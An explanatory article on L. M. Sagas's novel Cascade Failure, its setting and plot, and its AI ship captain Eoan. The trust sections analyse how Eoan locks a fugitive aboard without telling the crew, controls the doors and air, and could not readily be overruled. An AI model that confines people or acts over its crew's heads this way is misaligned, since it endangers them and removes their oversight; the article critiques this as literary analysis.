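# L. M. Sagas's Cascade Failure and its AI captain, Eoan

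## What is Cascade Failure, and who is aboard the ship?

*Cascade Failure* (2024) is a space opera, L. M. Sagas's first novel and the first of two books in the *Ambit's Run* series. The title is an engineering term for a breakdown in which one failed part causes the next to fail. The main characters are the crew of the Ambit, an old, much-repaired ship captained by Eoan, an artificial intelligence. They answer a distress call, find a settlement of corpses and discover that someone has written software to make a planet kill the people living on it.

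"L. M. Sagas" is a pseudonym, and SF Encyclopedia's *Sagas, L M* gives no legal name for her. Tor Publishing Group's *L. M. Sagas*, her publisher's biography, describes her as an intellectual property attorney in Nashville. According to Bell Lomax Moreton's *L. M. Sagas*, her literary agency's page, Tor's American arm bought her debut and its sequel in a pre-empt, an offer good enough that the seller skips an auction.

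Tor Books released the novel on 19 March 2024, according to Reactor's *Read an Excerpt From L.M. Sagas’ Cascade Failure* (2024), which had published the opening chapter three weeks earlier. Publishers Weekly's *Cascade Failure* gives the length as 416 pages. The 400-page sequel, *Gravity Lost*, followed on 23 July of the same year, according to NetGalley's *Gravity Lost*. There is no sign of a third book. SF Encyclopedia lists only these two in an entry updated on 15 June 2026, and FictionDB, a database of novels, lists no forthcoming books by Sagas.

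The publicity text that FictionDB reproduces compares the novel with *Firefly*, a television series about the crew of a small, shabby spaceship, and promises a "fierce, messy, chaotic space family". Stories in which unrelated people come to treat one another as kin are usually called found family stories. The captain of this family, Eoan, is a ship AI, an artificial mind that runs a spacecraft and usually speaks and acts through it. Ship AIs are common in science fiction, and discussions of them usually involve sentience and autonomy. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences and feelings, which is different from intelligence and from being human. Autonomy is the power to choose and act on one's own judgement. Eoan clearly has autonomy from the start, since they give the orders on the Ambit, and they object to the word "artificial" within a minute of meeting a stranger.

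Sagas counts Eoan among fiction's "messy" robots. In *Author Feature*, a piece for her publisher's "Robot Week", she listed her favourites, including Murderbot, the security machine in Martha Wells's novellas that would rather watch soap operas than kill anyone; Marvin, the depressed android of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*; and Ultron, the Marvel villain who decides to destroy humanity. She ended by recommending Eoan to anyone who likes robots with feelings.

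### The Trust, the Union and the Guild

The story takes place in the Spiral, a region of settled space with a rich centre and a poor frontier. Ships fresh from the centre are shiny, while more battered ones carry prospectors and workers further out to newly terraformed planets, whose air and climate engineers have altered so that people can live there. A shuttle to the outpost where the novel opens is cheap, but travelling further inward is expensive, so the penniless man in the first chapter is looking for a ship that will let him work for his fare. Earth still exists, and one of the crew grew up there.

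Three organisations hold the power. The Trust began as a handful of corporations that went out to settle space with no government above them. According to the first chapter, they then absorbed each other and everything smaller. The Trust has been doing this for centuries. The Union represents organised labour. According to Publishers Weekly, its power comes from controlling the workers the Trust needs to exploit new worlds, so neither side can do without the other.

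The Guild stands between them, and the narration in Reactor's excerpt describes it as "two parts paramilitary, one part gig economy". Thousands of crews in their own ships choose jobs from Guild-approved postings. They share one principle, the neutral preservation of life. The Guild's members are called rangers, and a council of captains leads them.

The Guild monitors the Trust and the Union, but either could overpower it, so it is weaker than SF Encyclopedia's phrase "under the aegis of a monitoring Guild" suggests. In the opening chapter of *Gravity Lost*, one crew member warns that the Guild must not question a valuable prisoner, in case the Trust and the Union decide that it is meddling, and another replies that neutrality may no longer be an option. A 2024 review of *Cascade Failure* on the independent book site The Quill to Live traces much of the plot to this arrangement, which leads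 to corruption and negligence, and these in turn produce a band of zealous rebels. The arrangement also helps explain why four people and a programmer in an old ship end up investigating a dead planet.

### The crew of the Ambit

The Ambit is a "gyreskimmer", a type of ship that went out of service when one of the characters was a boy. Its hull has mismatched parts and half a dozen layers of paint. Inside, the corridor walls are a soft blue or lavender, with plants and tapestries hung up. The galley has fresh apples and a noticeboard with years of scribbled messages, including a ban on spare parts in the kitchen and a warning that Bodie is lying about not having eaten. Bodie is presumably the ship's cat, whom Publishers Weekly singles out for praise.

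Eoan (pronounced "oh-ahn") is a Guild captain, and everyone aboard notices their curiosity first. They have no body, but they can project an image of a person with close-cropped hair, a patient smile and flowing robes, whose skin catches the light like a night sky. A visitor who tries to shake hands feels only a prickle of static. Eoan's voice comes from all sides at once. They control the ship's doors, can match a face against Guild records, and use earpieces to talk to crew members who are elsewhere. The narration refers to Eoan as "they", and in the sequel it gives their age as several centuries.

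Saint (surname Toussaint) is the executive officer, or second-in-command. He is a former soldier from Earth, in his late thirties and already grey, with enough metal in his bones to set off a security scanner. He takes the Guild's oath seriously and repeats it like a prayer. Years before the story begins, he was a friend and mentor to a younger ranger named Jal.

Nash (Natsuki Satou) is the ship's engineer and medic and, according to the publisher's description, sees little difference between the two jobs. She is an "augmented", a person with biomechanical additions to her body, and has fine polymer filaments running through her braids. She swears inventively and carries a bag of weapons. She knits small woollen creatures, which sit on top of the toolbox in the cargo bay.

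Jal, or Jalsen Red, is twenty-eight and comes from a mining moon. He was genetically engineered before birth, for work rather than thinking, as he sees it. He runs faster than almost anyone, hears and smells people before they reach him, and needs a lot of food. He wears tinted goggles because ordinary lamps hurt his sensitive eyes. A former crewmate wrote in his file that he "will either be the reason you die, or the reason you live". The Guild has branded him a deserter. (The Quill to Live attributes this to the Trust, but in the novel's first chapter he is hiding from the Guild.) He wants to get home to his sister Regan and his niece Bitsie.

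Anke, the last to come aboard, is a clever, anxious and socially awkward Guild programmer. Publishers Weekly calls her "he", but this looks like a mistake, because SoBrief's detailed online summary, *Cascade Failure*, gives her full name as Anneka Ahlstrom and uses "she" throughout.

Sagas first meant to tell the whole story through Jal, but she later added other point-of-view characters, as she explained in a podcast conversation with Broussard, *Ananda Lima & L. M. Sagas on the Devil and A.I*. Jal's old battle companion, for example, sees him quite differently from how he sees himself. Two characters can also notice different things about the same event, which let her hide information from the reader without cheating. She said she enjoyed the "bait and switch" moments this made possible, and the plot depends on at least one of them.

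### The plot

Jal is travelling home from the frontier under a false name when he walks up the open ramp of the Ambit, which Eoan has set as a trap for him at a crowded outpost. He bolts, recognises Saint's voice behind him, and is shot between the shoulders. Jal's own crew had earlier shot him and left him for dead, but Saint believes that Jal abandoned the Guild.

A distress beacon with a Guild code then draws the ship to a depot on a dead planet. The inhabitants lie mummified where they died. Only Anke is alive, nearly out of air in a collapsed ship, and Jal risks his life to pull her out. She blames the Deadworld Code, malicious software that turns a planet's terraforming systems against its inhabitants. Whoever uses it can pass off a massacre as an equipment failure. Anke has written a patch and needs another dead planet to test it on.

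The crew stops for supplies at Sooner's Weald, a trading post. Mercenaries working for the Trust have followed a hidden tracker there and chase the crew through the market. A second group, led by Isaiah Drestyn, also wants the Code. Drestyn lost his brother in a refinery fire and wants to expose the Trust, whatever the consequences.

On the planet Noether, Anke turns out to have been working with Drestyn. The Code infects the Ambit, and Saint begins to suffocate on board. Jal, wounded and cornered on a rooftop, throws himself off it to deliver the patch.

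Drestyn takes the Code to Lewaro, a Trust space station, intending to sacrifice everyone there so that the public will see what the Trust has made. Nash and a remorseful Anke keep the station from destroying itself. Saint fights Drestyn and saves Otho Yarden, the executive behind the Code. The crew captures Drestyn and secretly releases Yarden's records, but the Trust survives. Jal survives his fall and returns to his sister and niece.

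SoBrief gives the fullest account of the order of these events, though it is a little muddled about the middle, where it narrates Jal's leap under two separate headings. The ending is better supported. The first chapter of the sequel, *Gravity Lost*, refers to Jal's fall on Noether, Drestyn's plan for the station and the leaked records, and Library Journal's review of the sequel also describes the crew stopping Drestyn and reuniting Jal with his family.

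Accounts of the Trust's motive differ slightly. According to SoBrief, the Trust is clearing out colonies that have become unprofitable or troublesome, while The Quill to Live describes a scheme to kill planets once the corporations have finished extracting what they want. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since a mined-out planet is an expense if people still live there.

*Gravity Lost* begins about four months later. The crew has been guarding Drestyn in a Guild prison under the ice of one of Saturn's moons and is now handing him over to the Union. Kidnappers then take Jal's sister and demand that the crew break Drestyn out again. Drestyn knows many secrets about all three powers, and somebody inside the Guild turns out to be corrupt.

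## Does the ship's AI discover that it is sentient?

No, nothing in the published opening or in reviewers' accounts of the rest of the novel shows Eoan discovering that they can think or feel. Eoan is already a self-aware captain of long standing when Jal walks aboard. In Reactor's excerpt, Jal half recognises Eoan's name, and a minute later he remembers seeing it on his own transfer request, next to the word DENIED in red, so Eoan was a Guild captain while Jal was still a ranger. Eoan pronounces the name slowly, as if people usually get it wrong. When Jal finally realises what Eoan is, he has the impression that Eoan has had this conversation with other people.

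Reviewers treat Eoan's sentience as part of the set-up. Galesburg Public Library's reviewer, who read an advance copy, introduces "a sentient AI who captains the ship" and then moves on to Saint. Reviewers avoid giving away late twists, so they might not mention an awakening even if there were one. But SoBrief's summary covers the whole plot, through Jal's homecoming, and doesn't mention one either. The summary is machine-generated and muddles some events, so it is weak evidence, but it would be odd for it to miss something that important about a main character.

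Readers do describe Eoan as changing, but by learning about humans rather than by discovering sentience. Kit, who reviewed the audiobook on Goodreads, found a ship's AI who loves to learn and is "still continually figuring out what it meant to be human". Eoan could have had feelings for centuries, without ever doubting it, and still be puzzled by the people they live with. This reading also fits the publisher's description, which mentions an exploration of "the many ways to be—and not to be—human".

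### The first meeting

Jal is reading the noticeboard in the galley when somebody asks whether he needs help. This startles him more than it would most people, because he can normally hear and smell anyone who comes near, and he has never shared a room with another human without knowing it. Sagas gives the reader this clue that the speaker isn't human before she describes Eoan. Jal, who has a headache and hasn't eaten for nearly a day, doesn't follow it up.

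Jal at first takes Eoan for a human, and a beautiful one. Eoan's robes look vivid even through his tinted glasses, which turn everything else slightly green. Their voice is "a clear middle tone", and it comes from above and behind him although Eoan is standing in front. The narration calls Eoan "they" both while Jal assumes they are human and afterwards, so the pronoun doesn't mark Eoan as a machine. Kit mentions the pronoun as part of the book's "casual queerness", along with Nash's crush on Anke.

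The handshake confirms that Eoan is an AI. Jal's fingers pass through Eoan's offered hand, and he feels neither warmth nor cold. Eoan looks amused and asks whether he has figured it out.

Just before this, when Jal gives his name as Tegan, Eoan's nose wrinkles so briefly that Jal thinks he may have imagined it. On a human face, that would be an involuntary reaction to a lie. But Eoan's face is an image that they presumably control, so the wrinkle could be a habit picked up from people, a private joke, or real distaste that happens to show. Sagas leaves this open. Jal reads Eoan's expressions as he would read anyone's, and the narration encourages the reader to do the same, but a projected face is poor evidence of what, if anything, Eoan feels.

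Eoan's voice is also hard to interpret. Audiobook narrator Torian Brackett gives Eoan a "mix of coyness and kindness", according to AudioFile's review, quoted on Audible. Kit heard a "pleasant customer service tone". Both descriptions suit a captain welcoming aboard a man who is using a name Eoan knows is false.

### Eoan's argument

When Jal says "You're AI", Eoan answers, "Less of the A, if you don't mind." Eoan thinks "being engineered and being authentic aren't mutually exclusive", and that Jal of all people should know this.

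The A stands for "artificial", which can mean made by people, like artificial light, which is as real as sunlight, or imitation, like artificial flowers, which are not flowers. Eoan accepts the word "engineered" in the next sentence, so they object only to the suggestion that they are an imitation of something else.

Eoan argues that Jal was designed and is still a real person with a self of his own, so a designed being can have a real self. The logic works, because a single exception defeats the rule that nothing engineered is authentic. Eoan has also picked the listener well, because Jal could defend the rule only by denying that he is real himself.

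However, this argument supports less than Eoan might like. Being made does not rule out having a self, but many made things have none, such as the rover in the cargo bay. Whether Eoan has feelings is a further question. A sceptic could also point out that Jal's case is very different from Eoan's. Jal's designers altered a human being before birth. He grew up with a mother, whose advice he still repeats to himself, and he presumably has much the same kind of brain and nerves as other people. His feelings may come from the parts the engineers left alone, and as far as we learn from the opening, Eoan inherited nothing similar.

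Extending the point from Jal to Eoan requires another premise. The obvious candidate is functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. A functionalist would see no reason in principle why a mind in a ship's systems should feel less than one in a human brain. Someone who thinks feeling requires a living body would reject this premise, and nothing in the conversation would change their mind. Eoan never gets to defend it, because Jal isn't interested in philosophy at that moment.

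He takes "you of all people" to mean that Eoan knows about his altered genes, and he hears it as a threat. He replies that Eoan doesn't know him. Eoan concedes this, then mentions that his name isn't Tegan. Authenticity is already an awkward subject for him. He has given a false name and claimed to bring no trouble with him, and he practised his request for work so often on the shuttle that he falls back on it when he can think of nothing better to say.

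Jal also believes that his makers settled what he could be, which Eoan's remark contradicts. In the opening lines he reflects that he wasn't made to be a thinker, and later he lists thinking with fasting among the things he wasn't designed for. Yet when Eoan shows him his enlistment photograph, he reasons quickly and well, despite being hungry and close to panic. He realizes that anyone might scan a face, but only people with access to Guild records could match the scan to his record, so this must be the Guild captain whose name he once saw on a form. This proves nothing about Eoan, but it does show an engineered person doing something he believes he wasn't designed to do.

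When he says the title aloud, "Guild Captain Eoan", they answer, "The one and only, as far as I'm aware." From a human captain this would be a pleasantry, but a program might have copies, so Eoan could mean "as far as I'm aware" literally. Either way, they think of themselves as an individual well before anything in the plot could have taught them to.

Nash blurs the line between born and made a little further. Jal notices the filaments in her hair and takes her for an augmented, a rare sight on the frontier, but he never wonders whether she is a real person. Her presence makes Eoan less of an oddity aboard the Ambit than they would be elsewhere. But Nash is a human with machinery added, so her implants, like Jal's genes, are not evidence about whether a mind with no human body can feel.

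### How Eoan changes

Sagas takes it for granted that robots in stories can feel. In her piece on messy robots, she describes Marvin, the depressed android, as a failed prototype from a programme called "Genuine People Personalities". The name is a joke about product labels, but she treats his depression, anxiety and ennui as things he actually feels, and as a mess that "we can all relate to sometimes". Marvin's personality is his own even though somebody manufactured it, which is close to Eoan's position.

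She comes nearest there to describing how a machine might grow when she writes about Murderbot, which she says "somehow stumbles into its own brand of humanity" while getting into trouble it would have preferred to avoid. She also likes IG-11, the bounty-hunting droid in the television series *The Mandalorian*, who becomes a babysitter because somebody reprograms him. Eoan's development looks more like Murderbot's, since the changes reviewers describe come from living with people and none of them mentions anyone reprogramming Eoan.

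SoBrief gives the fullest account of those changes. At first Eoan watches the crew with "a scientist's detachment and a friend's hope", and nudges Saint and Jal towards mending their friendship. As Jal and Anke settle in, Eoan learns to care about them and to fear losing them. Then the Deadworld Code infects both the ship and Eoan. Eoan is still recovering when the crew goes after Drestyn, and directs the others with new empathy. While Jal is in hospital, Eoan, shaken by nearly dying, thinks about family and sacrifice. By the end, Eoan is the crew's friend as well as its captain.

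Some of this is probably too neat. At the beginning, Eoan already hopes as a friend does, so they can hardly need to learn to care from nothing. Years of household messages cover the galley's noticeboard, so the Ambit was a home before Jal arrived. It seems more likely that Eoan already cared about Saint and Nash, and that the infection taught Eoan what it is like to be in danger. A mind without a body has little reason to fear bullets, but malicious software threatens both Eoan and the people breathing the ship's air.

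SoBrief also describes Eoan as programmed to learn and explore, which raises the question of whether their curiosity is really theirs. Eoan's reply to Jal suggests that it can be, since Jal's speed is his own even though his designers gave it to him.

According to SoBrief, Eoan ends by embracing "the messy, beautiful reality of being human". That is hard to reconcile with the author's own publicity. Audible's description of the Literary Hub podcast episode *Ananda Lima & L. M. Sagas* lists "anthropomorphic but decidedly not human characters" among the subjects the two writers discussed. Lima's was the Devil, and Broussard, the host, mentioned jokes about how the Devil differs from an AI ship's captain. The wording is the programme's, not Sagas's, but it fits the galley scene, where Eoan looks like a person but has no smell. Eoan probably acquires something closer to Murderbot's "own brand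 of humanity" than to humanity itself.

Readers disagree about how much of this reaches the page. orionmerlin, a reviewer on StoryGraph, thought Eoan "more human than half the actual humans" but less important to the plot than they should have been. Utopia State of Mind's *Cascade Failure by L.M. Sagas* praises the detail with which Sagas makes Eoan part of the family, but asks for more of the centuries-old character's history. The publisher's description of the sequel, on Tor's blog, lists Eoan first among four crew members, the other three human, who will fight for what they love and learn truths about themselves. Self-discovery in this series is therefore not limited to the AI.

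### Is Eoan a point-of-view character?

The question matters because Eoan's face is a projection. In the first chapter, the reader knows Eoan only through Jal, who has to guess Eoan's feelings from a smile and a voice. If a later chapter followed Eoan's thoughts and the narrator wrote that Eoan was afraid, there would be little doubt that Eoan has feelings, since a novelist can make it true that a character is afraid.

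Sagas values the difference between the two positions. She told Broussard that several viewpoints let the reader see characters by "being in their heads and then being outside of their heads". Her example was Jal, whom she called a "golden retriever kind of character", sweet-natured but able to kill. Goodreads' *Cascade Failure Quotes* collects passages that readers have copied out. In one, Nash decides that a man with sleepless eyes and scars, presumably Jal, is one of the "sunshine people", whose warmth draws everyone towards them, though Jal would not expect to be described that way.

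The same page has a conversation between Saint and Jal in which the narration reports the ache in Saint's throat, so Nash and Saint clearly have viewpoints of their own. A Goodreads reviewer, ivanareadsalot, also counts Anke as a viewpoint character and disliked both her chapters and Nash's. A reader on BookWyrm, a social reading site, says that the author "switches perspectives" to show some of the characters' thoughts, and that each crew member has feelings, beliefs and a history. That could include Eoan, but the reader does not name them, and neither do the others who discuss the viewpoints.

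Eoan may well be a viewpoint character, since SoBrief describes them thinking about family at the hospital and fearing loss. But Eoan could have said these things aloud, and none of these accounts establishes that Sagas wrote any scenes from their point of view.

Responding to Sagas, Broussard said of the whole cast that "we don't know what's going on in somebody else's head" and that the best we can do is try to talk, or perhaps read their stories. Jal has not yet made much effort to talk with Eoan, since he ends their first conversation by running for the door.

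## Why does the crew trust an AI captain?

The crew has good reason to like Eoan. Saint and Nash have apparently shared a ship with Eoan for years, and in the published opening Eoan is courteous even to a wanted man who lies to the captain. But the same chapter shows how easily Eoan can shut someone in, and neither the chapter nor the reviews mention anything that would protect the crew if Eoan turned against them.

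### What Eoan controls

Eoan can carry out many orders that a human captain would need other people to carry out. In Reactor's excerpt, Eoan evidently opens and closes the outer hatch, and knows who Jal is before appearing. As the hatch locks, Jal's ears pop because the ship has switched on its own air supply. The chapter doesn't show Eoan adjusting the air, but Eoan presumably controls it as well as the hatch, and everyone aboard depends on that air during a flight.

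Rank gives Eoan access to Guild records as well, so they can learn a good deal about a stranger who knows nothing about them.

Still, Eoan can't handle tools or carry food. When Jal arrives, Nash is out looking over a merchant's cables and Saint is fetching groceries. The Ambit is old, but Jal can tell that someone, presumably Nash, has taken care of the parts that matter. If Eoan's mind runs on the ship's hardware, Eoan and Nash depend on each other about equally, Eoan for repairs and Nash for air. The hatch also has a panel that takes a code, so the humans can probably open it without asking Eoan.

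### The trap

The trap works because Jal is looking for any ship that doesn't belong to the Guild. He has already turned away from one vessel with the Guild's flag on its hull. He is about a dozen steps from a second, whose crew stands outside staring at the walkway, when the Ambit's cargo door drops open. The Ambit is a Guild ship too, but it has no flag, only a number and a name above one wing.

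He calls out twice from the cargo bay. Nobody answers, although Eoan can presumably hear him. The hatch rises behind him, too fast for him to reach it, and locks. He kicks it once and goes to look for the crew or another way out. Eoan lets him walk past the sick bay and into the galley before speaking, and then behaves like a host. Eoan agrees that anyone could use more help, suggests better terms than the one meal a day he asks for, and invites him to give his name, which they already know.

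Eoan displays Jal's enlistment photograph, with an orange banner scrolling across it, only after he gives a false name. Jal concludes that Eoan saw him in the hangar and opened the door for him. Some readers missed this, including Sasha on Goodreads, who says the Ambit picks Jal up "by sheer accident". Publishers Weekly describes him as "lured aboard", and The Quill to Live adds that Eoan had been looking specifically for him. The chapter supports Publishers Weekly's description, since the door opens just when Jal needs it and shuts once he is inside, but it doesn't make clear whether Eoan had been searching for long or only recognised him that day.

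Jal heads down the corridor because fewer doors will give Eoan fewer chances to block him in. He is already halfway down it when Eoan says "Please, don't". An image of Eoan appears in front of him and asks him to stay, but he goes straight through it. Two more images, one by the sick bay and one at the entrance to the cargo bay, continue the same speech. Eoan says they only need a moment to discuss things and is sure they can sort everything out, but by the last image Eoan's face has gone flat.

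The images can't physically hold him, and Eoan doesn't try to slow him down by shutting doors, changing the air, or doing anything else. This may be restraint, though Eoan has little need to do more while the hatch is locked.

Then the hatch opens because Saint and Nash are back, though Sagas doesn't say whether they used the code or Eoan let them in. Jal vaults over the rover, slides between them and gets out onto the gangway. Saint shouts his name, Jal stumbles, and a shot hits him between the shoulders. Sagas doesn't say who fired, but nothing suggests it was Eoan. Saint is the obvious candidate, since the publisher's description calls him a "don't make me shoot you" XO, but Nash was standing next to him, and Saint had been holding a crate of vegetables a few seconds earlier.

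Saint dropped the crate when he saw Jal, and Nash was clearly wondering what this man was doing on her ship, so neither of them had known he was there. Eoan had locked Saint's former friend, now a fugitive, inside the crew's home without telling Saint. Eoan may not have had time to warn him, but can talk to absent crew members by earpiece. The Quill to Live names "making choices for others" as one of the novel's themes, and Eoan does this here to both men, most seriously to Jal.

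It is hard to tell what Eoan wanted. Jal's old transfer request, with Eoan's name beside the refusal, suggests that Jal once asked to join this crew, but it is unclear from the excerpt who turned him down. According to The Quill to Live, the story sets aside the reason for the trap once the distress call comes in.

### What the trust rests on

Saint and Nash have far more experience to judge Eoan by than Jal does. Jal half recognises the heavy, straight handwriting on a note banning spare parts in the galley, and reads it in a gruff voice that turns out to be Saint's. The other notes on the board look years old. Somebody keeps dried fruit and wafers among the wrenches for anyone who gets hungry while working. People usually trust whoever is at the controls after a long run of uneventful journeys, though none of this proves that the crew is safe with Eoan.

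Eoan's conduct also earns them some trust. They plead with Jal when they could threaten him, and he seems to come round to them. Sasha says that the crew keeps him in handcuffs for only the first few pages and that he then fits in "remarkably quickly". She thinks the novel rushes this. Jal has just walked into a trap that Eoan set, and he might reasonably take longer to forgive them.

Eoan and the crew care about each other. Rob, another Goodreads reviewer, writes that a revelation about Jal's past, roughly halfway through the book, "emotionally affects every member of the crew, even the ship's A.I." A captain who is upset on a crew member's behalf is easier to trust than one who only follows regulations. A reader on Hardcover, a site for tracking and reviewing books, enjoyed Eoan's curiosity about everything and thought Nash and Saint were clearly close despite their arguments. That closeness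 may make Eoan easier to live with, because each human has another human to turn to.

Eoan's Guild rank probably matters most to Saint, who takes his oath seriously. Because of it, even Jal says "All due respect, Captain" while badly frightened. But the rank explains obedience better than trust. Jal fears Eoan because Eoan holds that rank, and his own years in the Guild have given him no confidence in its officers.

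Everyone aboard also depends on Eoan, but that doesn't explain the crew's trust. Once the hatch locks, Jal relies on Eoan for air and a way out as completely as Saint ever has on a long flight, yet he doesn't trust Eoan at all. Saint and Nash must therefore have some other reason for their confidence, and their dependence makes it more dangerous for that confidence to be misplaced.

### Could anyone overrule Eoan?

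Nobody in the opening chapter challenges Eoan's right to command, and no reviewer describes a mutiny or a serious dispute over it. Only Jal, who hasn't joined the crew, disobeys Eoan.

The Guild could presumably give Eoan orders, since a council of captains leads it, but the novel seems to contain little about how. A BookWyrm reader did not get much sense of "what guild hierarchy Captain Eoan existed in". Aboard the ship, Saint, the second-in-command, would naturally replace an unfit captain. It is difficult to see how he could replace Eoan, who controls the locks that a crew would use to confine a human captain. Nash could probably disconnect something important, though that might also cut off the air.

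Saint and Nash could leave the Ambit at the outpost. The hangar holds at least two other Guild ships, and the Guild has thousands of crews, so they could look for a place on another ship if they were afraid of Eoan. Instead, they return with potatoes and citrus fruit. This is decent evidence that they stay by choice, though they can leave only in port.

The Quill to Live's review of the sequel, *Gravity Lost*, criticizes the book for separating the crew in its first fifth only to reunite them. The plotting may be clumsy, but it shows that people can leave the Ambit and that they return.

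### Anke's betrayal

The person who betrays the crew is a human. Rob warns that readers will refuse to believe the betrayal, but he doesn't name the traitor. Library Journal's review of the sequel, quoted by Tor Publishing Group, also lists betrayal among the first novel's themes. SoBrief identifies the traitor as Anke. Its summary isn't conclusive on its own, but it fits Rob's warning, because he calls Anke "all-round lovable" and readers would resist believing that a lovable character had betrayed the crew.

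The crew had reasons to trust her. They had pulled her out of a wreck, she worked for the Guild, and she knew more about the Deadworld Code than anyone else aboard. But they couldn't tell from any of this whether she shared their goals. According to SoBrief, she wanted the Trust exposed and was prepared to let the crew suffer for it.

Anke's case also shows that Eoan's access to records is of little use in judging whom to trust. The Guild's file let Eoan identify Jal at once, but it was wrong about his desertion. Anke, as far as anyone knew, was a Guild programmer in good standing. Anyone relying on the records would have locked up Jal and trusted Anke. Eoan can watch everyone on the ship without knowing what they intend, and no account describes Eoan seeing through Anke in time.

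The crew could carry on without Anke afterwards, though Jane, who reviewed the sequel on Goodreads, missed her. The crew could hardly leave Eoan behind and still fly the Ambit.

### Does the novel earn this trust?

Eoan lets a man the Guild wants join the crew, which could presumably get a Guild captain into trouble. They answer a distress call and follow what they find there into a conflict with the most powerful organisation in the Spiral. In *Gravity Lost*, Eoan helps break Drestyn out of Union custody for the sake of Jal's family, a great risk for an officer of the neutral Guild. In a Goodreads review of the first novel, KMart Books admired characters who "make hard choices" and make mistakes, and Eoan's choices seem to be among the hard ones.

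But Eoan takes all of these risks for the crew. The crew also face the danger that Eoan might one day want something Saint and Nash don't, and use the hatch or the air to get it. No reviewer describes a conflict like that. The closest the novel comes is the trap, where Eoan does use the hatch to get what they want, but events work out in Eoan's favor. The distress call distracts everyone, Jal turns out not to deserve his reputation, and Saint gets his friend back. If Jal had been as dangerous as a deserter's record might suggest, locking him in with the crew's home at his mercy would have looked reckless, and Saint would have had good reason to be angry.

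The Quill to Live's reviewer noticed a similar softening in Jal's story. The reviewer thought the later revelations about his desertion reduced his responsibility to make him more likeable, and wished the characters had been "a little less 'Good'". The same complaint applies to Eoan. Sagas seems to assume that Eoan means well and to focus on making readers fond of them. This is reasonable in a found family story, since people don't usually plan for a relative turning on them, but it leaves the risk of Eoan turning on the crew largely untested.

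In her piece on messy robots, Sagas observes that a title like Murderbot leads people to expect a machine that goes "full Skynet", after the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. She enjoys that the truth is mostly the opposite. The first chapter of *Cascade Failure* plays on the same expectation. A door locks, a voice comes from everywhere, and the mind behind it is more or less offering breakfast. The reversal works only if Eoan is as well-meaning as they appear.

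The sequel, *Gravity Lost*, doesn't seem to change Eoan's position as captain. The Quill to Live's review mentions them once, misspelled "Eowen", as one of the four who go to free Drestyn. The reviewer wanted the crew to talk more about their predicament, so there was probably no long argument over whether Eoan should lead them into it. Readers do report a closer relationship. Cassidy, on Goodreads, writes that the book explores Saint's connections to Jal, Nash and Eoan deeply, and KMart Books was moved to see Eoan form genuine bonds.

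Lydia Wales, another Goodreads reviewer, says the sequel also has "a couple glancing sentences from Eoan's perspective" about Jal and Saint. Eoan may have had a viewpoint in *Cascade Failure* too. Laura, who gave up on that book halfway, counted five viewpoints, and the main cast has only four humans. Amanda Sola, however, lists only those four as viewpoint characters. If Laura is right, readers have a better reason to trust Eoan than the crew does, because the narrator can tell them what Eoan wants, while Saint and Nash have to judge by what Eoan says and does.

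## How did critics and readers respond to the book and its AI?

Most critics and readers liked *Cascade Failure*, mainly for the crew and their feelings about one another. The most common complaint was that the story is familiar. Professional reviewers said very little about Eoan. Ordinary readers said more, but disagreed about whether Eoan is among the best or the dullest things in the book.

### Professional reviews

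Publishers Weekly called the novel "a resounding success" and praised its quick adventures and the touching way it settles personal conflicts. The review uses only one adjective for Eoan, "philosophical".

BookPage gave *Cascade Failure* a starred review, which marks a special recommendation, and reviewed it together with Grace Curtis's *Floating Hotel*, another found family story in space. The reviewer mentions "an AI ship captain" without naming Eoan, but counts Eoan among the "five people" who begin the story tense and end it inseparable. The review says each of the five has a history of post-traumatic stress, abuse and abandonment. It is hard to see how that applies to Eoan, so the reviewer was probably thinking of the humans.

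The magazine later chose the novel for *The Best SFF & Horror of 2024*, a list of ten books. It is the only one the list describes as a spaceship story. Its one-sentence summary is about the crew's painful histories and does not mention an AI.

Library Journal called the book "an entertaining series starter". Its reviewer names Eoan but doesn't say that Eoan is an AI. AudioFile does, describing "a holographic ship-AI who loves humans". The lines from Booklist on Tor Publishing Group's page praise an "epic quest" and the friendships in it but don't mention Eoan. The publisher chose those lines, so the full review may mention Eoan.

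SF Encyclopedia is the least enthusiastic. It calls the series "slightly spoofish" and lists the "AI-governed Starship" among devices from the "SF Megatext", science fiction writers' shared stock of ideas. The entry doesn't explain "spoofish", but it may refer to the book's jokes about present-day culture. White, in *Cascade Failure Review*, loved the novel but found these jokes a "glaring flaw". White couldn't see why anyone in the distant future would remember the arcade game Frogger or borrow a line from the film *Notting Hill*.

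All of these reviews are short, and much of their space goes to the plot, so they are weak evidence about how well Sagas wrote Eoan. They do suggest that reviewers no longer find an AI captain unusual enough to need much comment.

### The case for and against the book

People who love the novel usually love the characters. SciFi Fan Letter's *Book Review* (2024) calls them "neurotic in complementary ways" and lists no faults in the book. Rob, on Goodreads, cried through the last 200 pages. Some readers also admire the action. White thought the climax was close and was happy to find that the book was only about halfway through.

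The Quill to Live gave the novel seven out of ten. Its reviewer, Alex, thought the characters were stock types but was surprised by how much their quarrels and reconciliations hurt. Alex thought these scenes felt raw because Sagas shows each from only one side. Alex also liked the small number of settings, since the crew spends little time travelling. Apart from the softening of Jal's past, Alex's main objection was that the ending is tidy even though the crew solves only part of the problem. Alex couldn't tell whether Sagas was preparing something bigger or was simply new to writing novels.

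The Quill to Live's second review calls the sequel, *Gravity Lost*, good but slightly disappointing. Its reviewer, Alex, had no complaints about the gunfights. But because the setting is so corrupt, Alex had wanted Sagas to question the conventions of found family stories, and felt that she "only half delivered". The prose, "deliciously dense" in the first book, now seemed repetitive, with characters describing each other all over again. Alex had also hoped to see Drestyn argue with the crew, but he mostly stays in the background, apart from one chapter from his point of view, which Alex thought superb.

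Many reviewers call the plot unoriginal, but this often doesn't bother them. Galesburg Public Library's reviewer found "nothing particularly original here" and had fun anyway. Amanda Sola thought much the same.

The wordiness drove more people away. Dee, in *Entertaining enough*, complains that Sagas spoils the pace by stopping at emotional moments to write whole paragraphs about a character's state of mind. Aaron liked the characters and the plot but gave up after the halfway point because he had expected a fast adventure. juno, who finished the sequel with some effort, estimated that every thought and action came with two descriptive phrases, and felt this left the reader nothing to work out.

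BookPage's reviewer praised the same habit, saying that the inner monologues explain why the characters are bad at talking to each other and so keep their misunderstandings from becoming annoying. Readers' opinions of the book probably depend a good deal on how much they enjoy this.

Opinions of the setting vary too. A BookWyrm reader wanted "a little bit more heft to the worldbuilding" but thought Sagas was good on how corporations and unions can work too closely together. Halfway through the book, Laura still had no clear idea what the Union, the Trust and the Guild were, but Alex thought the world was strong enough to make the dead planets matter.

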